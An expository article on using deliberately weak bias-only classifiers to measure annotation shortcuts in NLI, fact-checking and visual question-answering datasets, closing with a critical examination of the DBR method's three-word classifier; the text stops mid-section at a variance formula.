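# Measuring the shortcuts in a training dataset with a deliberately weak bias-only model

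## Shortcuts in training data and the idea of a bias-only model

A bias-only model is a classifier that learns to predict each example's label from only part of the example, usually a part that should not be enough to determine the answer. Researchers train such models to find out how much of a dataset a machine could solve without doing the intended task. They often keep the model weak on purpose, with few parameters or very little training, so that it learns only easy patterns. Many of the best-studied cases come from natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another, the hypothesis.

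*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the problem with an NLI pair. The premise is "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock," and the hypothesis is "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." The correct label is contradiction, which a reader can infer because people who sell sticks take money for them. But negation words appear far more often in contradictions than elsewhere in the dataset, so a classifier that never receives the premise can beat chance by predicting contradiction whenever it finds "not" in the hypothesis.

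The pattern comes from the way people wrote the sentences. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) built the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), described in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, by showing crowdworkers the caption of a photo, without the photo, and asking them to write one caption that was definitely true, one that might be true, and one that was definitely false. Workers therefore wrote each sentence to fit a label, and those with many captions to get through had good reason to reuse a formula. To write a false sentence, they could negate the caption or say that the people in the photo were asleep, since a sleeping person cannot be doing what the caption describes. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, found "sleeping", "asleep" and "sleeps" all among SNLI's ten leading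 contradiction words. For neutral sentences workers tended to add a purpose or a cause, and for entailed ones they replaced specific words with general ones. The instructions may have encouraged the habit of generalizing, because their worked example turned "Two dogs are running through a field" into "There are animals outdoors". Gururangan and colleagues later found "animal" and "outdoors" among the five words most strongly tied to entailment.

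Physicians annotated MedNLI, a clinical dataset with premises from patients' notes. Herlihy and Rudinger (2021), in *MedNLI Is Not Immune*, found the same kind of traces there, so hurried crowdworkers are not the whole explanation. Contradictions in MedNLI negate the premise outright or assert that the patient is in good health.

Poliak and colleagues measured how strongly a word $w$ indicates a label $l$ with the ratio $p(l \mid w) = \text{count}(w, l)/\text{count}(w)$. In SNLI, the ratio for contradiction is 1.00 for "Nobody", which occurs 52 times, and 0.84 for "no". But such words are rare. None of the five words that Gururangan and colleagues found most typical of SNLI contradictions occurs in more than 3.2% of them. Some cues are not words. For example, neutral hypotheses in SNLI tend to be longer than entailed ones. Because the signal is spread across many small cues, there is good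 reason to train a classifier on the hypotheses instead of listing suspicious words.

The individual examples can still be correct. The hypothesis about the woman with the bamboo sticks does contradict its premise. The skew is in the dataset as a whole, and it has exceptions. In a later NLI dataset, a hypothesis saying that 8 million dollars for emergency housing "was still not enough" is labeled neutral.

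### Shortcuts, and the tests that expose them

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in a given dataset but may fail on other data, and that is not what the task's designers want to test. Researchers also use "bias", "artifact" or "heuristic" to mean much the same thing, and "bias" has this meaning in "bias-only model".

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) use a toy example to show why shortcuts are hard to notice. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were always at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but fell to random guessing when the layout changed. It had learned position and ignored shape, since either one was enough to classify every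 training picture correctly.

Testing on new pictures with the old layout is in-distribution testing. The test data come from the same source as the training data, so the shortcuts still work. An out-of-distribution test for shortcuts uses data in which they no longer work, and only this kind of test can distinguish a network that learned shape from one that learned position.

A full-input model receives the whole example, which in NLI means both sentences. An epoch is one pass through the training examples. For each example, the model produces one score per label, and the softmax function turns the scores $u_1, \dots, u_K$ into probabilities $e^{u_j}/\sum_k e^{u_k}$, which are positive and sum to 1. The model predicts the label with the highest probability. With three labels, a model that has learned nothing useful about an example gives each label a probability of about one third.

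The majority baseline is the accuracy of always answering with the most common label. It is 34.3% on SNLI's test set, because workers wrote one sentence for each label, and 85.27% on Add-one RTE, a small dataset about adjectives that Poliak and colleagues included in their survey. An accuracy of 85% from a hypothesis-only model would therefore be alarming on SNLI, but on Add-one RTE it would be no better than the majority baseline.

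### The datasets and the test sets built against them

SNLI has 570,152 sentence pairs, all built on photo captions. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced its successor, MNLI, which was collected in nearly the same way. MNLI has 433,000 pairs, with premises from ten genres, including telephone calls, fiction and the 9/11 report. Five genres appear in the training set. The "matched" evaluation examples come from those five and the "mismatched" ones from the other five. For the study of shortcuts, both sets are in-distribution, because the workers who wrote the hypotheses had the same habits across genres. When Gururangan and colleagues tested a classifier that saw only the hypotheses, its accuracy was less than two points lower on the mismatched set than on the matched set.

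For the fact-checking dataset *FEVER*, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) had annotators write 185,445 claims by altering sentences from Wikipedia and then label each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. In trials, most annotators struggled to negate a claim except by adding "not". The researchers redesigned the interface to discourage this, with limited success. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) reported in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* that 83% of the training claims containing "did not" are labelled "refuted".

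The Quora Question Pairs (QQP) dataset contains over 400,000 pairs of questions, each labeled by whether the two questions have the same meaning. Here the shortcut lies in the relation between the two questions. *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) reports that 80% of the roughly 1,000 pairs made of exactly the same words are paraphrases. Assuming that questions with the same words have the same meaning therefore works well on this dataset, even though it is a bad rule for English in general.

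Four test sets attack these shortcuts, each by a different construction.

- **HANS** targets word overlap in NLI. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, generated 30,000 pairs from templates, and in half of them the hypothesis reuses the premise's words without following from it: "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor". MNLI's training set offers little protection, with 2,158 examples that support the overlap rule and 261 that contradict it.
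- **MNLI-hard** is the part of MNLI's test data that a hypothesis-only classifier got wrong. Gururangan and colleagues thus used a bias-only model to make it, and it excludes only the shortcuts which that particular classifier had found.
- **FEVER Symmetric** makes each claim appear once with evidence that supports it and once with evidence that refutes it. Schuster and colleagues took a claim such as "Tim Roth is an English actor" with its evidence, wrote a counterpart in which both claim and evidence say "American", and crossed the two. Every phrase in the claims then goes with each label exactly half the time.
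- **PAWS** consists of pairs with nearly the same words in a different order. Flights from New York to Florida are not flights from Florida to New York.

*DBR* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on making language models less dependent on shortcuts, lists scores on all of these for BERT. BERT is a language model from 2018 that was for years the standard starting point for such classifiers.

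| Training data | Accuracy on the ordinary development set | Accuracy on test sets built against shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84.5% (mismatched) | HANS 62.4%; MNLI-hard 77.0% |
| FEVER | 85.6% | Symmetric, version 1: 55.1%; version 2: 63.1% |
| QQP | 91.0% | PAWS 33.5% |

Guessing gives 50% on HANS, so 62.4% is poor. In the part of PAWS that Zhang and colleagues built from Quora questions, 31.3% of the pairs are paraphrases, so BERT barely improves on a model that calls every pair a paraphrase. *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (2019) reports almost the same result, 91.3% on QQP and 32.2% on PAWS.

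These scores come from models that are now outdated, and they show only that a particular trained model relied on a shortcut. How much of MNLI a shortcut could solve is a property of the dataset, and measuring it requires training a model that can use only the shortcut.

### What a bias-only model computes

Let $x$ be an example, $y$ its label and $b(x)$ the part of the example that carries the suspected shortcut. A full-input model estimates $p(y \mid x)$. A bias-only model estimates $p(y \mid b(x))$ and never receives the rest. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) define it this way in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, and Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, spell out the training objective, which is to make

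$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(y_i \mid b(x_i))$$

as small as possible over the $N$ training examples. This is the ordinary loss for a classifier. An example adds almost nothing to it when the model gives the correct label a probability near 1, and a great deal when that probability is near 0. Put $x_i$ in place of $b(x_i)$ and the formula describes a full-input model.

In NLI, $b(x)$ is most often the hypothesis, and in fact-checking, the claim without its evidence. It can also be a set of features computed from the text. For the overlap shortcut that HANS targets, Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues gave their bias-only model syntactic heuristics and similarity features. These features compare the two sentences, so the model receives information from both, but only what the features capture.

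If $b(x)$ carried no information about the label, then $p(y \mid b(x))$ would equal $p(y)$ for every example. The best strategy would be to always answer with the most common label, and accuracy on new examples would stay at the majority baseline. Accuracy reliably above the baseline therefore means that $b(x)$ carries information about the label, but it does not show whether that information should count as a shortcut.

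### Measuring a dataset and debiasing a model

Researchers put bias-only models to two uses, often with the same code, and the difference matters for how one reads their numbers.

The first use of a bias-only model is to measure a dataset. Poliak and colleagues proposed that every report on a new NLI dataset include the accuracy of a hypothesis-only model, as a more informative floor than the majority baseline. The practice has since spread to benchmarks that combine text with images, where $b(x)$ is the question without the picture. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trains a text-only model on part of a benchmark's questions and scores it on the rest, to audit the data rather than a model. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) applies similar probes to benchmarks that test whether a model recognises unanswerable questions about images.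 In one older test set, the wording alone separated answerable from unanswerable questions perfectly, because its makers had produced the unanswerable ones by deleting answer options or filling in standard templates. On the paper's new dataset, a question-only probe reached 48.22%, no better than the 50% expected from guessing.

Some checks with similar names are less strict. *LookAnything* (2026) presents a model that works out where people in a picture are looking, and tests a "blind" version that was trained without images but receives them at test time. The blind version's low scores suggest that it learned little of use from the training text alone, but because it sees the images during the test, it does not estimate $p(y \mid b(x))$.

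The second use is debiasing, which means training a main model that relies less on shortcuts. The bias-only model identifies the examples that shortcuts can solve, so that the main model learns less from them. In the simplest scheme that Utama and colleagues describe, each training example gets the weight $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability that the bias-only model gives to the correct label. An example therefore gets a weight of 0.05 if $p$ is 0.95, and 0.9 if $p$ is 0.1. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues instead multiply the two models' predicted probabilities during training, which leaves the main model little to learn from examples that the bias-only model gets right. They discard the bias-only model after training.

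Using a bias-only model for debiasing requires less justification than using it for measurement. For debiasing, the model is good enough if the main model improves on HANS or PAWS, whatever the bias-only model's accuracy means. In measurement that accuracy is the result, and no later step would reveal a mistake in it. The bias-only model in DBR, a debiasing method, is a classifier that receives three words of each example. Li and colleagues built it to decide how often to hide those words from the main model, and DBR's debiasing results do not show that the classifier's accuracy measures a property of MNLI.

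Measuring shortcuts with a bias-only model requires deciding what the model may see, how weak it must be, and what its accuracy means. The accuracy depends on whether the input is a whole hypothesis, an overlap score, or a handful of words that another model picked out. How researchers weaken the model varies more than the standard description suggests. Utama and colleagues let their shallow model read the entire example and relied on scant training to confine it to surface patterns, while Brown and colleagues used a language model with seven billion parameters and relied on withholding the image to limit it. A hypothesis can hint at its label through an annotator's habits, through knowledge of the world, or because someone leaked the correct answer when choosing the features. All three raise the accuracy, so accuracy alone doesn't show which is present.

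## What the bias-only model is allowed to see

Anyone who trains a bias-only model must first choose its input, $b(x)$. Published models use four kinds.

The most common input is one part of the example, such as a hypothesis, a claim or a question on its own. Some researchers cut the input further. *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2019) uses a dataset of questions about pictures and gives the bias-only model just the question's type, one of 65 categories based on its opening words, such as "What color is". Other models receive hand-designed features, such as the share of the hypothesis's words that also appear in the premise. A program can also pick a few telling words from each example, as it does for DBR's three-word classifier. The model can even receive the whole example if it is too small or too briefly trained to make full use of that example.

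Withholding information, unlike weakening the model, makes it clear in advance which shortcuts the model cannot find. A hypothesis-only model can learn that "nobody" usually means contradiction, but it cannot learn that words shared with the premise usually mean entailment. Each choice of input therefore tests one guess about where the shortcut lies, and low accuracy is evidence only against that guess.

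### Hypotheses without premises

Poliak and colleagues trained a hypothesis-only model on ten NLI datasets. They started from InferSent, then a competitive NLI system, and removed the part that reads the premise. The remaining model uses a recurrent network to read the hypothesis in both directions, condenses it into one vector and passes the vector to a small classifier. They trained it for up to 20 epochs, so the missing premise was the only serious restriction.

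| Dataset | Sentence pairs (approx.) | Majority baseline | Hypothesis-only model | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 570,000 | 34.28% | 69.00% | 34.72 |
| SPR | 150,000 | 65.44% | 86.57% | 21.13 |
| MNLI (matched) | 433,000 | 35.45% | 55.52% | 20.07 |
| SciTail | 25,000 | 60.04% | 66.56% | 6.52 |
| JOCI | 30,000 | 57.26% | 62.61% | 5.35 |
| FN+ | 150,000 | 57.48% | 61.11% | 3.63 |
| SICK | 10,000 | 56.87% | 56.87% | 0 |
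| MPE | 10,000 | 42.40% | 42.40% | 0 |
| Add-one RTE | 5,000 | 85.27% | 85.27% | 0 |
| DPR | 3,400 | 49.95% | 49.95% | 0 |

These accuracies are from the test sets, except for MNLI, which uses the development set. The model clearly beat the majority baseline on six datasets. On SPR it also beat the best published result for systems that read both sentences, which was 80.6%. SPR's hypotheses come from templates that turn older linguistic annotations into sentences such as "The judge was aware of the dismissing", so a large gain can arise even when crowdworkers didn't write the hypotheses. In FN+, a program replaced words with supposed paraphrases, and some of the non-entailed hypotheses are broken English, like "That is the way the system creations", which a model can detect without the premise.

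On the other four datasets, the model gave every example the same label. Their hypotheses may still contain shortcuts, because these are the four smallest datasets in the survey and the model may have had too little to learn from. Every dataset with 25,000 pairs or more showed a gain. The DPR results make this explanation more plausible. DPR tests whether a system can identify what a pronoun refers to. The premise might be "People raise dogs because they are obedient", and the hypothesis repeats it with a noun in place of "they". Since the hypothesis contains nearly everything in the premise, Poliak and colleagues thought this design should favor a hypothesis-only model as much as any could. The model still scored at chance, and the best published system that used both sentences did no better.

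The gains also depend on how the labels are distributed. On SciTail, the model reached 66.56% on both the development set and the test set. The most common label covers 50% of the development set and 60% of the test set, so the gain was 16.18 points on the first and 6.52 on the second.

### Questions without images

ReXVQA is a benchmark of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters on the 572,952 training questions, with all the images removed. On held-out questions, it outscored every frontier multimodal model in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The base model came out a year before the benchmark, so it is unlikely to have seen the test questions in its original training. The fine-tuned model must have relied on the wording of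 the questions and answers, general knowledge about chest X-rays, and regularities in how the benchmark was put together.

Asadi and colleagues also tested four existing multimodal models from 2025 on six benchmarks, with and without the images. Without them, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average. GPT-5.1 correctly answered 456 of the 1,042 microscopy questions in MicroVQA (44%) without the images, compared with 61.5% with them. These figures are harder to interpret than the ReXVQA result. Naming the benchmark in the prompt raised accuracy, which suggests that the models had learned something about the benchmark in training. And when the researchers told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks where they tried this.

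Removing part of the input only at test time is a different experiment from training a model without it. Kang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Modality Fault Lines*, object that removing a whole channel, such as the sound or the picture, changes the task. If accuracy drops, the model may have relied on that channel, or it may be handling unfamiliar input badly. This is a good objection to test-time removal, but a much weaker one to a bias-only model, because that model is also trained without the missing part.

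Gururangan and colleagues trained a classifier much simpler than BERT on the hypotheses alone from MNLI, an NLI dataset, and it scored 53.9%, where guessing gives 33.3%. Huang and Zhu (2021), in *Statistically Profiling Biases in Natural Language Reasoning Datasets and Models*, trained BERT on complete MNLI pairs and removed the premises only from the test data. BERT scored 36.7%, so removing the premises only at test time greatly understated how well the labels can be predicted from the hypotheses.

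There is also a formula for what the withheld part contributes. Suppose that one model is the best possible predictor of the answer from the question alone, and another is the best possible predictor from the question and the image. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) shows that their losses on a dataset $D$ differ by

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta_{\text{text}}) - \mathcal{L}(\theta^*) = \beta(D),$$

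where $\beta(D)$ is how much the image reveals about the answer to someone who already has the question. If $\beta(D)$ is close to zero, ordinary training barely rewards a model for using the image.

$\beta(D)$ measures how much the image adds, while the gain over the majority baseline measures how much the question alone reveals about the answer. Both can be large. In SNLI, for instance, a model given only the hypothesis reached 69% accuracy, and the best system at the time reached 89.3% with both sentences.

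### Words and phrases in the hypothesis

A hypothesis-only model could use anything in the sentence, including its grammar and meaning. Restricting the information available to the model can show how much of it is needed. Gururangan and colleagues used fastText, a classifier that treats a sentence as an unordered collection of words and pairs of adjacent words. It scored 67.0% on SNLI, only two points below the recurrent network of Poliak and colleagues.

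Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *HypoNLI*, trained classifiers on lists of suspicious words and phrases. Each phrase "pattern" has up to three words, possibly with gaps between them. They kept a pattern if it occurred in at least 50 training hypotheses and more than half of those had the same label. One example is "A # # outdoors.", where each # stands for any word. In SNLI, 95.9% of the hypotheses that match it are entailed. They made a second list, of single words, in the same way. Both lists are fixed for the whole dataset, whereas DBR picks words separately for each example.

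| Input to the classifier | SNLI | MNLI (matched) |
|---|---|---|
| None (majority baseline) | 34.3% | 35.4% |
| Single words from the list | 60.2% | 49.8% |
| Patterns of up to three words | 64.4% | 52.9% |
| All words of the hypothesis (fastText) | 67.2% | 53.7% |

Single words alone account for 79% of fastText's gain over the majority baseline on both SNLI and MNLI. Patterns account for 91% of the gain on SNLI and 96% on MNLI. So most of the signal fastText uses in the hypothesis is stock words and phrases.

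A list of phrases misses some cues, such as sentence length. Gururangan and colleagues found that about half of the SNLI hypotheses with 12 or more tokens (words and punctuation marks) are neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer are entailed.

### Features that compare the two sentences

A hypothesis-only model can't detect cues that depend on the premise, such as word overlap. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses use only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. Since the three labels are about equally common, a rule that labels every such hypothesis "entailment" would be right about 96% of the time. The rule would apply to only 3% of the pairs, but milder forms of overlap are more common.

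To capture this shortcut in MNLI, Clark and colleagues gave a linear classifier five features:

- whether all words in the hypothesis appear in the premise;
- whether the hypothesis is a subsequence of the premise;
- the percentage of hypothesis words that appear in the premise;
- the average distance from a premise word to the closest hypothesis word;
- the largest of those distances.

The distances come from word vectors, which are lists of numbers that place words with similar meanings near each other. If $d(p,h)$ is the cosine distance between the vectors of a premise word $p$ and a hypothesis word $h$, and the premise has $n$ words, the average is

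$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{p}\min_{h} d(p,h).$$

These two features let the classifier treat "dog" and "puppy" as a near match. *Mind the Trade-off* (Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych, 2020) uses the same set of features and specifies that the subsequence must be contiguous.

One pair in HANS has the premise "The doctor near the actor danced" and the hypothesis "The actor danced". All the hypothesis words appear in the premise, where they form a contiguous stretch, and the percentage of overlapping words is 100. These features all point to entailment, although the premise describes the doctor dancing, not the actor.

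Overlap does little to distinguish neutral hypotheses from contradictory ones, so Clark and colleagues forced their model to give those two labels equal probability. The model therefore distinguishes only entailed from not entailed, and its accuracy should not be compared with that of a hypothesis-only model that distinguishes all three labels.

"Word overlap" also means different things in different papers. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues left out the word-vector distances and added two other features: a check for whether the hypothesis is a complete branch of the premise's grammatical tree, and similarity scores computed with BERT. A model with BERT's representations of both sentences has much more information about them than one that counts shared words.

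Hand-made features can also draw on knowledge of a particular test set. For a question-answering dataset, Clark and colleagues built a bias-only model that prefers sentences sharing many words with the question. They made a second version that ignores pronouns and numbers, because they knew the misleading sentences in the test set never share those with the question. Their best debiasing method scored 51.8 out of 100 with this version and 48.3 with the original. Using this knowledge helps with debiasing for that test set but makes the features less suitable as a general measure of the training data.

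### Different inputs, different rankings

Bias-only models given different inputs detect different shortcuts, so they can rank the same two datasets in opposite orders. This happens, for example, with two NLI datasets that Vania, Chen and Bowman (2020) collected from news text in *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples*. For Base-News, workers wrote the hypotheses, as they had for MNLI. For Sim-News, a program paired similar sentences from the news archive and workers only chose the labels.

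Judged by a hypothesis-only model, Base-News appears to have stronger shortcuts than Sim-News. The model scored 47.8% when trained and tested on Base-News, almost ten points above the majority baseline of 38.1%. When trained and tested on Sim-News, it scored 38.8%, below the baseline of 44.3%. The test sets have fewer than 230 pairs each, so the exact figures are uncertain. But the Sim-News model had more than twice as much training data, so its lower score is unlikely to be due to a shortage of examples.

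Word overlap reverses the order of the datasets. Vania and colleagues measured it as the number of distinct words two sentences share, divided by the number that occur in either. In the Sim-News training data, the average is 46.6% for entailed pairs and at most 23.0% for the other labels. In Base-News it is 23.5% for entailed pairs and about 18% for the rest. They did not train a classifier on overlap alone, but it would clearly have had a stronger cue to the label in Sim-News.

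In this case, automatic pairing had replaced one shortcut with another, but someone who ran only the hypothesis-only test might have concluded that automatic pairing eliminates shortcuts.

The overlap model that Utama and colleagues describe in *Mind the Trade-off* classifies almost 80% of QQP's training examples correctly. It gives the correct label a probability above 0.8 for 53% of QQP's examples but only 12% of MNLI's. Part of this difference is probably because QQP has two labels and MNLI has three.

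Even among cues in the same part of the example, the ranking of datasets can depend on how many cues the test includes. In the SWAG dataset, a system chooses the right continuation of a text from four options, so guessing scores 25%. Huang and Zhu found that RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, still scored 58.4% after they removed the opening text from the test questions. Yet SWAG did not stand out when they ranked ten datasets by their five strongest individual cues, most of which were single words. They explain that SWAG has more cues than the other nine datasets combined, so the top five are only a small part of the problem.

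Debiasing experiments also suggest that bias-only models given these different inputs learn separate shortcuts. In tests by Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, an ordinary BERT model scored 77.6% on the hard part of MNLI and 61.9% on HANS. Correcting its training with a hypothesis-only model raised the hard MNLI score to 79.2% but lowered the HANS score to 60.4%. Using the overlap model instead raised the HANS score to 66.3% and hardly changed the hard MNLI score. Both scores improved substantially only when the two bias-only models were used together, reaching 78.6% on hard MNLI and 68.0% on HANS.

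## A classifier that sees three words of each example

Most bias-only models start from a researcher's guess about where the shortcut is. Li and colleagues wanted to avoid this, since people can only list the shortcuts they already know about. In their method, divergence-based regularization (DBR), a fully trained BERT model picks three words from each example, and a small classifier tries to predict the label from those words alone. On MNLI, the classifier labels 97.25% of the examples correctly, compared with 55.5% for the hypothesis-only model of Poliak and colleagues, which was given whole sentences.

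### Picking the words

The identification model, which picks the words, is an ordinary BERT classifier. Li and colleagues trained it on the full training set for 12 epochs, and it reads both sentences, so it is neither weak nor bias-only. They then measured how much each token in an example (a word or part of one) contributes to the probability that this model assigns to the correct label.

They do this with integrated gradients, a method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. A gradient is the rate at which a model's output changes when its input changes slightly. A plain gradient can be zero even when the output depends heavily on the input. Take the function $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1-x)$, where $\text{ReLU}(z)$ is $z$ if $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. It rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and is flat after that. At $x=2$ the gradient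 is 0, which suggests that the input doesn't matter, although changing $x$ to 0 would lower $f$ from 1 to 0.

Integrated gradients averages the gradient over the whole path from a neutral baseline to the actual input, and multiplies the average by the distance travelled. In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half. The average is 0.5, the distance is 2, and the attribution is 1, which is the full change in $f$. DBR uses the same calculation for a whole sentence pair:

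$$g(x) = (x - x') \odot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_x f_y\!\left(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\right)$$

Here $x$ contains the vectors that represent the tokens, $x'$ is a baseline in which all these vectors are zero, and $f_y$ is the probability of the correct label $y$. The sum approximates the average in $m$ steps, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually suffice. Computing the attributions requires the correct label, because $f_y$ appears in the formula.

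Integrated gradients has good theoretical support. Its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline, a property called completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that it is the only method of its kind with certain desirable properties. Other researchers found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, gave sets of axioms that only integrated gradients satisfies. Still, axioms can't determine the right way to assign credit in every case. If a function returns the smaller of two inputs, 1 and 3, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first, while a rival method splits it evenly. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between the two somewhat subjective. Such cases should be common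 in NLI, where the label depends on how words in one sentence relate to words in the other.

DBR also gives up completeness. Each token has 768 attributions, one for each number in its vector, and DBR combines them by taking the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of their squares. The norm discards the attributions' signs, so a word that pushed the model away from the correct label can rank as high as one that pushed it towards that label. The three tokens with the largest norms become the example's "shortcut words".

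In one MNLI pair, the premise is "sweeney we are flying low" and the hypothesis is "we are flying low to the ground". BERT's attribution falls mainly on "sweeney", which Li and colleagues call a shortcut word. But a surname in a premise is unlikely to predict the label across the dataset. A shortcut is a regularity over many examples, and a high attribution shows only that one prediction depended heavily on one word.

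Even when BERT relies on a shortcut word, the attribution method may miss it. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* by inserting made-up tokens into movie reviews and online comments so that these tokens alone determined the label. They trained BERT until it classified at least 99.7% of such examples correctly. A good attribution method should then rank the inserted token first. Integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline, applied to probabilities as in DBR, ranked it first for only 29%, 41% and 59% of the examples in the three datasets. The L2 norm of the plain gradient did so for 99% in all three.

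This result doesn't transfer directly to DBR, because Bastings and colleagues summed each token's integrated gradients, while DBR takes their norm. With plain gradients, averaging the entries instead of taking the norm cut the success rate from 99% to about 40%, so DBR's version may work much better than the one they tested. DBR also keeps three tokens, which gives it more chances to include the right one. Still, Li and colleagues didn't test whether their method finds the words BERT relies on most, and there is little reason to assume it does.

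Mengnan Du, one of DBR's authors, had used nearly the same attributions in an earlier debiasing method. *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models* (Du, Manjunatha and colleagues, 2021) reports that the top-ranked word of an MNLI pair was in the hypothesis for 76% of entailed pairs, 95% of contradictions and 96% of neutral pairs. In FEVER, it was in the claim for 84% to almost 100% of examples, depending on the label. So DBR's three words probably come mostly from the sentence that the annotators wrote, which is where hypothesis-only models find their cues.

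### The classifier and its accuracy

An encoder turns each of the three words into a vector of 768 numbers. Li and colleagues join the vectors end to end and feed the resulting 2,304 numbers to a one-layer network with 100 hidden units and ReLU, which produces a probability for each label. The network has about 231,000 adjustable weights.

The classifier was trained for one epoch on 1,000, 2,000 or 3,000 random examples from the training set, in batches of 18. With 2,000 examples, that is 112 weight updates. It was then tested on 10,000 other examples from the same training set. These were new to the small classifier, but the identification model had already trained on them, with their labels.

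The classifier reached 97.25% on MNLI with 2,000 training examples and 95.68% on FEVER with 3,000. Li and colleagues concluded that it "effectively quantifies the degree of shortcuts in the training samples". BERT scored 84.5% on new MNLI examples when it could read both sentences in full, and Schuster and colleagues got 61.7% on FEVER from a BERT model that read only the claims. The classifier scored higher with three words than BERT did with the complete pair, which is a reason to suspect that the choice or encoding of the words revealed the correct label.

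The paper omits several results that would help to interpret the accuracy. Li and colleagues tried three training sizes but report accuracy for only one per dataset, so it is unclear whether accuracy was still rising or had been just as high with 1,000 examples. They also give no majority baseline. This hardly matters on MNLI, where the labels are nearly balanced, but it matters more on FEVER, because the training set has a different mix of labels from the development set, where the baseline is 33.3%. They report no accuracy for QQP, although it is one of the three datasets on which they tested DBR.

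The most useful missing control is a classifier that receives three random words from each example. If it also did well, the high accuracy would have little to do with the words that BERT picked. The paper also doesn't specify whether the word vectors come from BERT as downloaded or from the identification model after 12 epochs of training on the labels, or whether the encoder receives each word alone or as part of its sentence. BERT's vector for a word in a sentence also reflects the words around it, so a classifier that receives three such vectors may have information about many more than three words.

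### What the selected words have in common

Li and colleagues did check which words the identification model had picked. They used local mutual information (LMI), which Schuster and colleagues had applied to phrases in FEVER. For a word $w$ and a label $l$,

$$\text{LMI}(w,l) = p(w,l)\cdot\log\frac{p(l \mid w)}{p(l)}.$$

The logarithm measures how much more common the label is among occurrences of the word than overall. The factor $p(w,l)$ is the share of all counted words that are this word in an example with this label, so it gives more weight to frequent words. Without it, rare words dominate the ranking, since a word that occurs twice can easily have the same label both times.

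The weighting can also push a weak cue up the list. In FEVER's training claims, 88% of the occurrences of "unable to" are in refuted claims, compared with 50% for "to be", but "to be" has the higher LMI because it is so common. With three equally frequent labels, a word that makes up 1% of the text and goes with one label 90% of the time has an LMI of about 0.009 (using natural logarithms). A word that makes up 12% of the text and goes with that label only 40% of the time has almost the same LMI.

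Li and colleagues counted only the words that the identification model had picked, so their values are not comparable with those for FEVER. For contradiction, "not" has the highest LMI (0.0227), followed by "no" (0.0223) and "never" (0.0117). For entailment, the top words are "the" (0.0089) and "and" (0.0027). The contradiction words are well-known giveaways in MNLI, which suggests that the identification model does pick up some shortcuts. "The" probably ranks high because it is very common and slightly more frequent in entailment examples.

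Li and colleagues also thought that some of the entailment words carried no useful information. They took the ten leading words for each label, removed the words on both lists, and ran DBR again. Accuracy rose from 68.6% to 68.9% on HANS. It rose by 0.2 points on one version of FEVER Symmetric and fell by 0.2 on the other. These differences are too small to support their interpretation that masking such words harms the model's understanding. In other researchers' experiments, accuracy on HANS typically had a standard deviation of one to four points across repeated runs of the same debiasing method.

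A few words at the top of a list are also a poor guide to most examples. Du and colleagues ranked the words in the training data by LMI and checked how often the model's attributions pointed to the top 5%. In MNLI, at least one of the three words that mattered most to the model was in this group for 66% of the examples. In FEVER, the figure was 31%. DBR's classifier still got over 95% of its FEVER examples right.

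Computing LMI on two sets of data makes it more convincing. *Fool Me Twice* (2021), which introduced a fact-checking dataset collected through a game, compares the leading two-word phrases in training and development data. In FEVER, phrases such as "did not" are highly predictive in both. The new dataset has no such phrases, and a claim-only classifier also does much worse on it than on FEVER. Li and colleagues computed LMI on training data only.

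### A score for each example

Accuracy describes a dataset as a whole, but DBR needs to know which individual examples to treat as shortcut examples. It derives a "shortcut degree" from the small classifier's probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_K$ for the $K$ labels. The starting point is their variance,

$$s^2 = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j=1}^{K}(p_j - \bar{p})^2,$$

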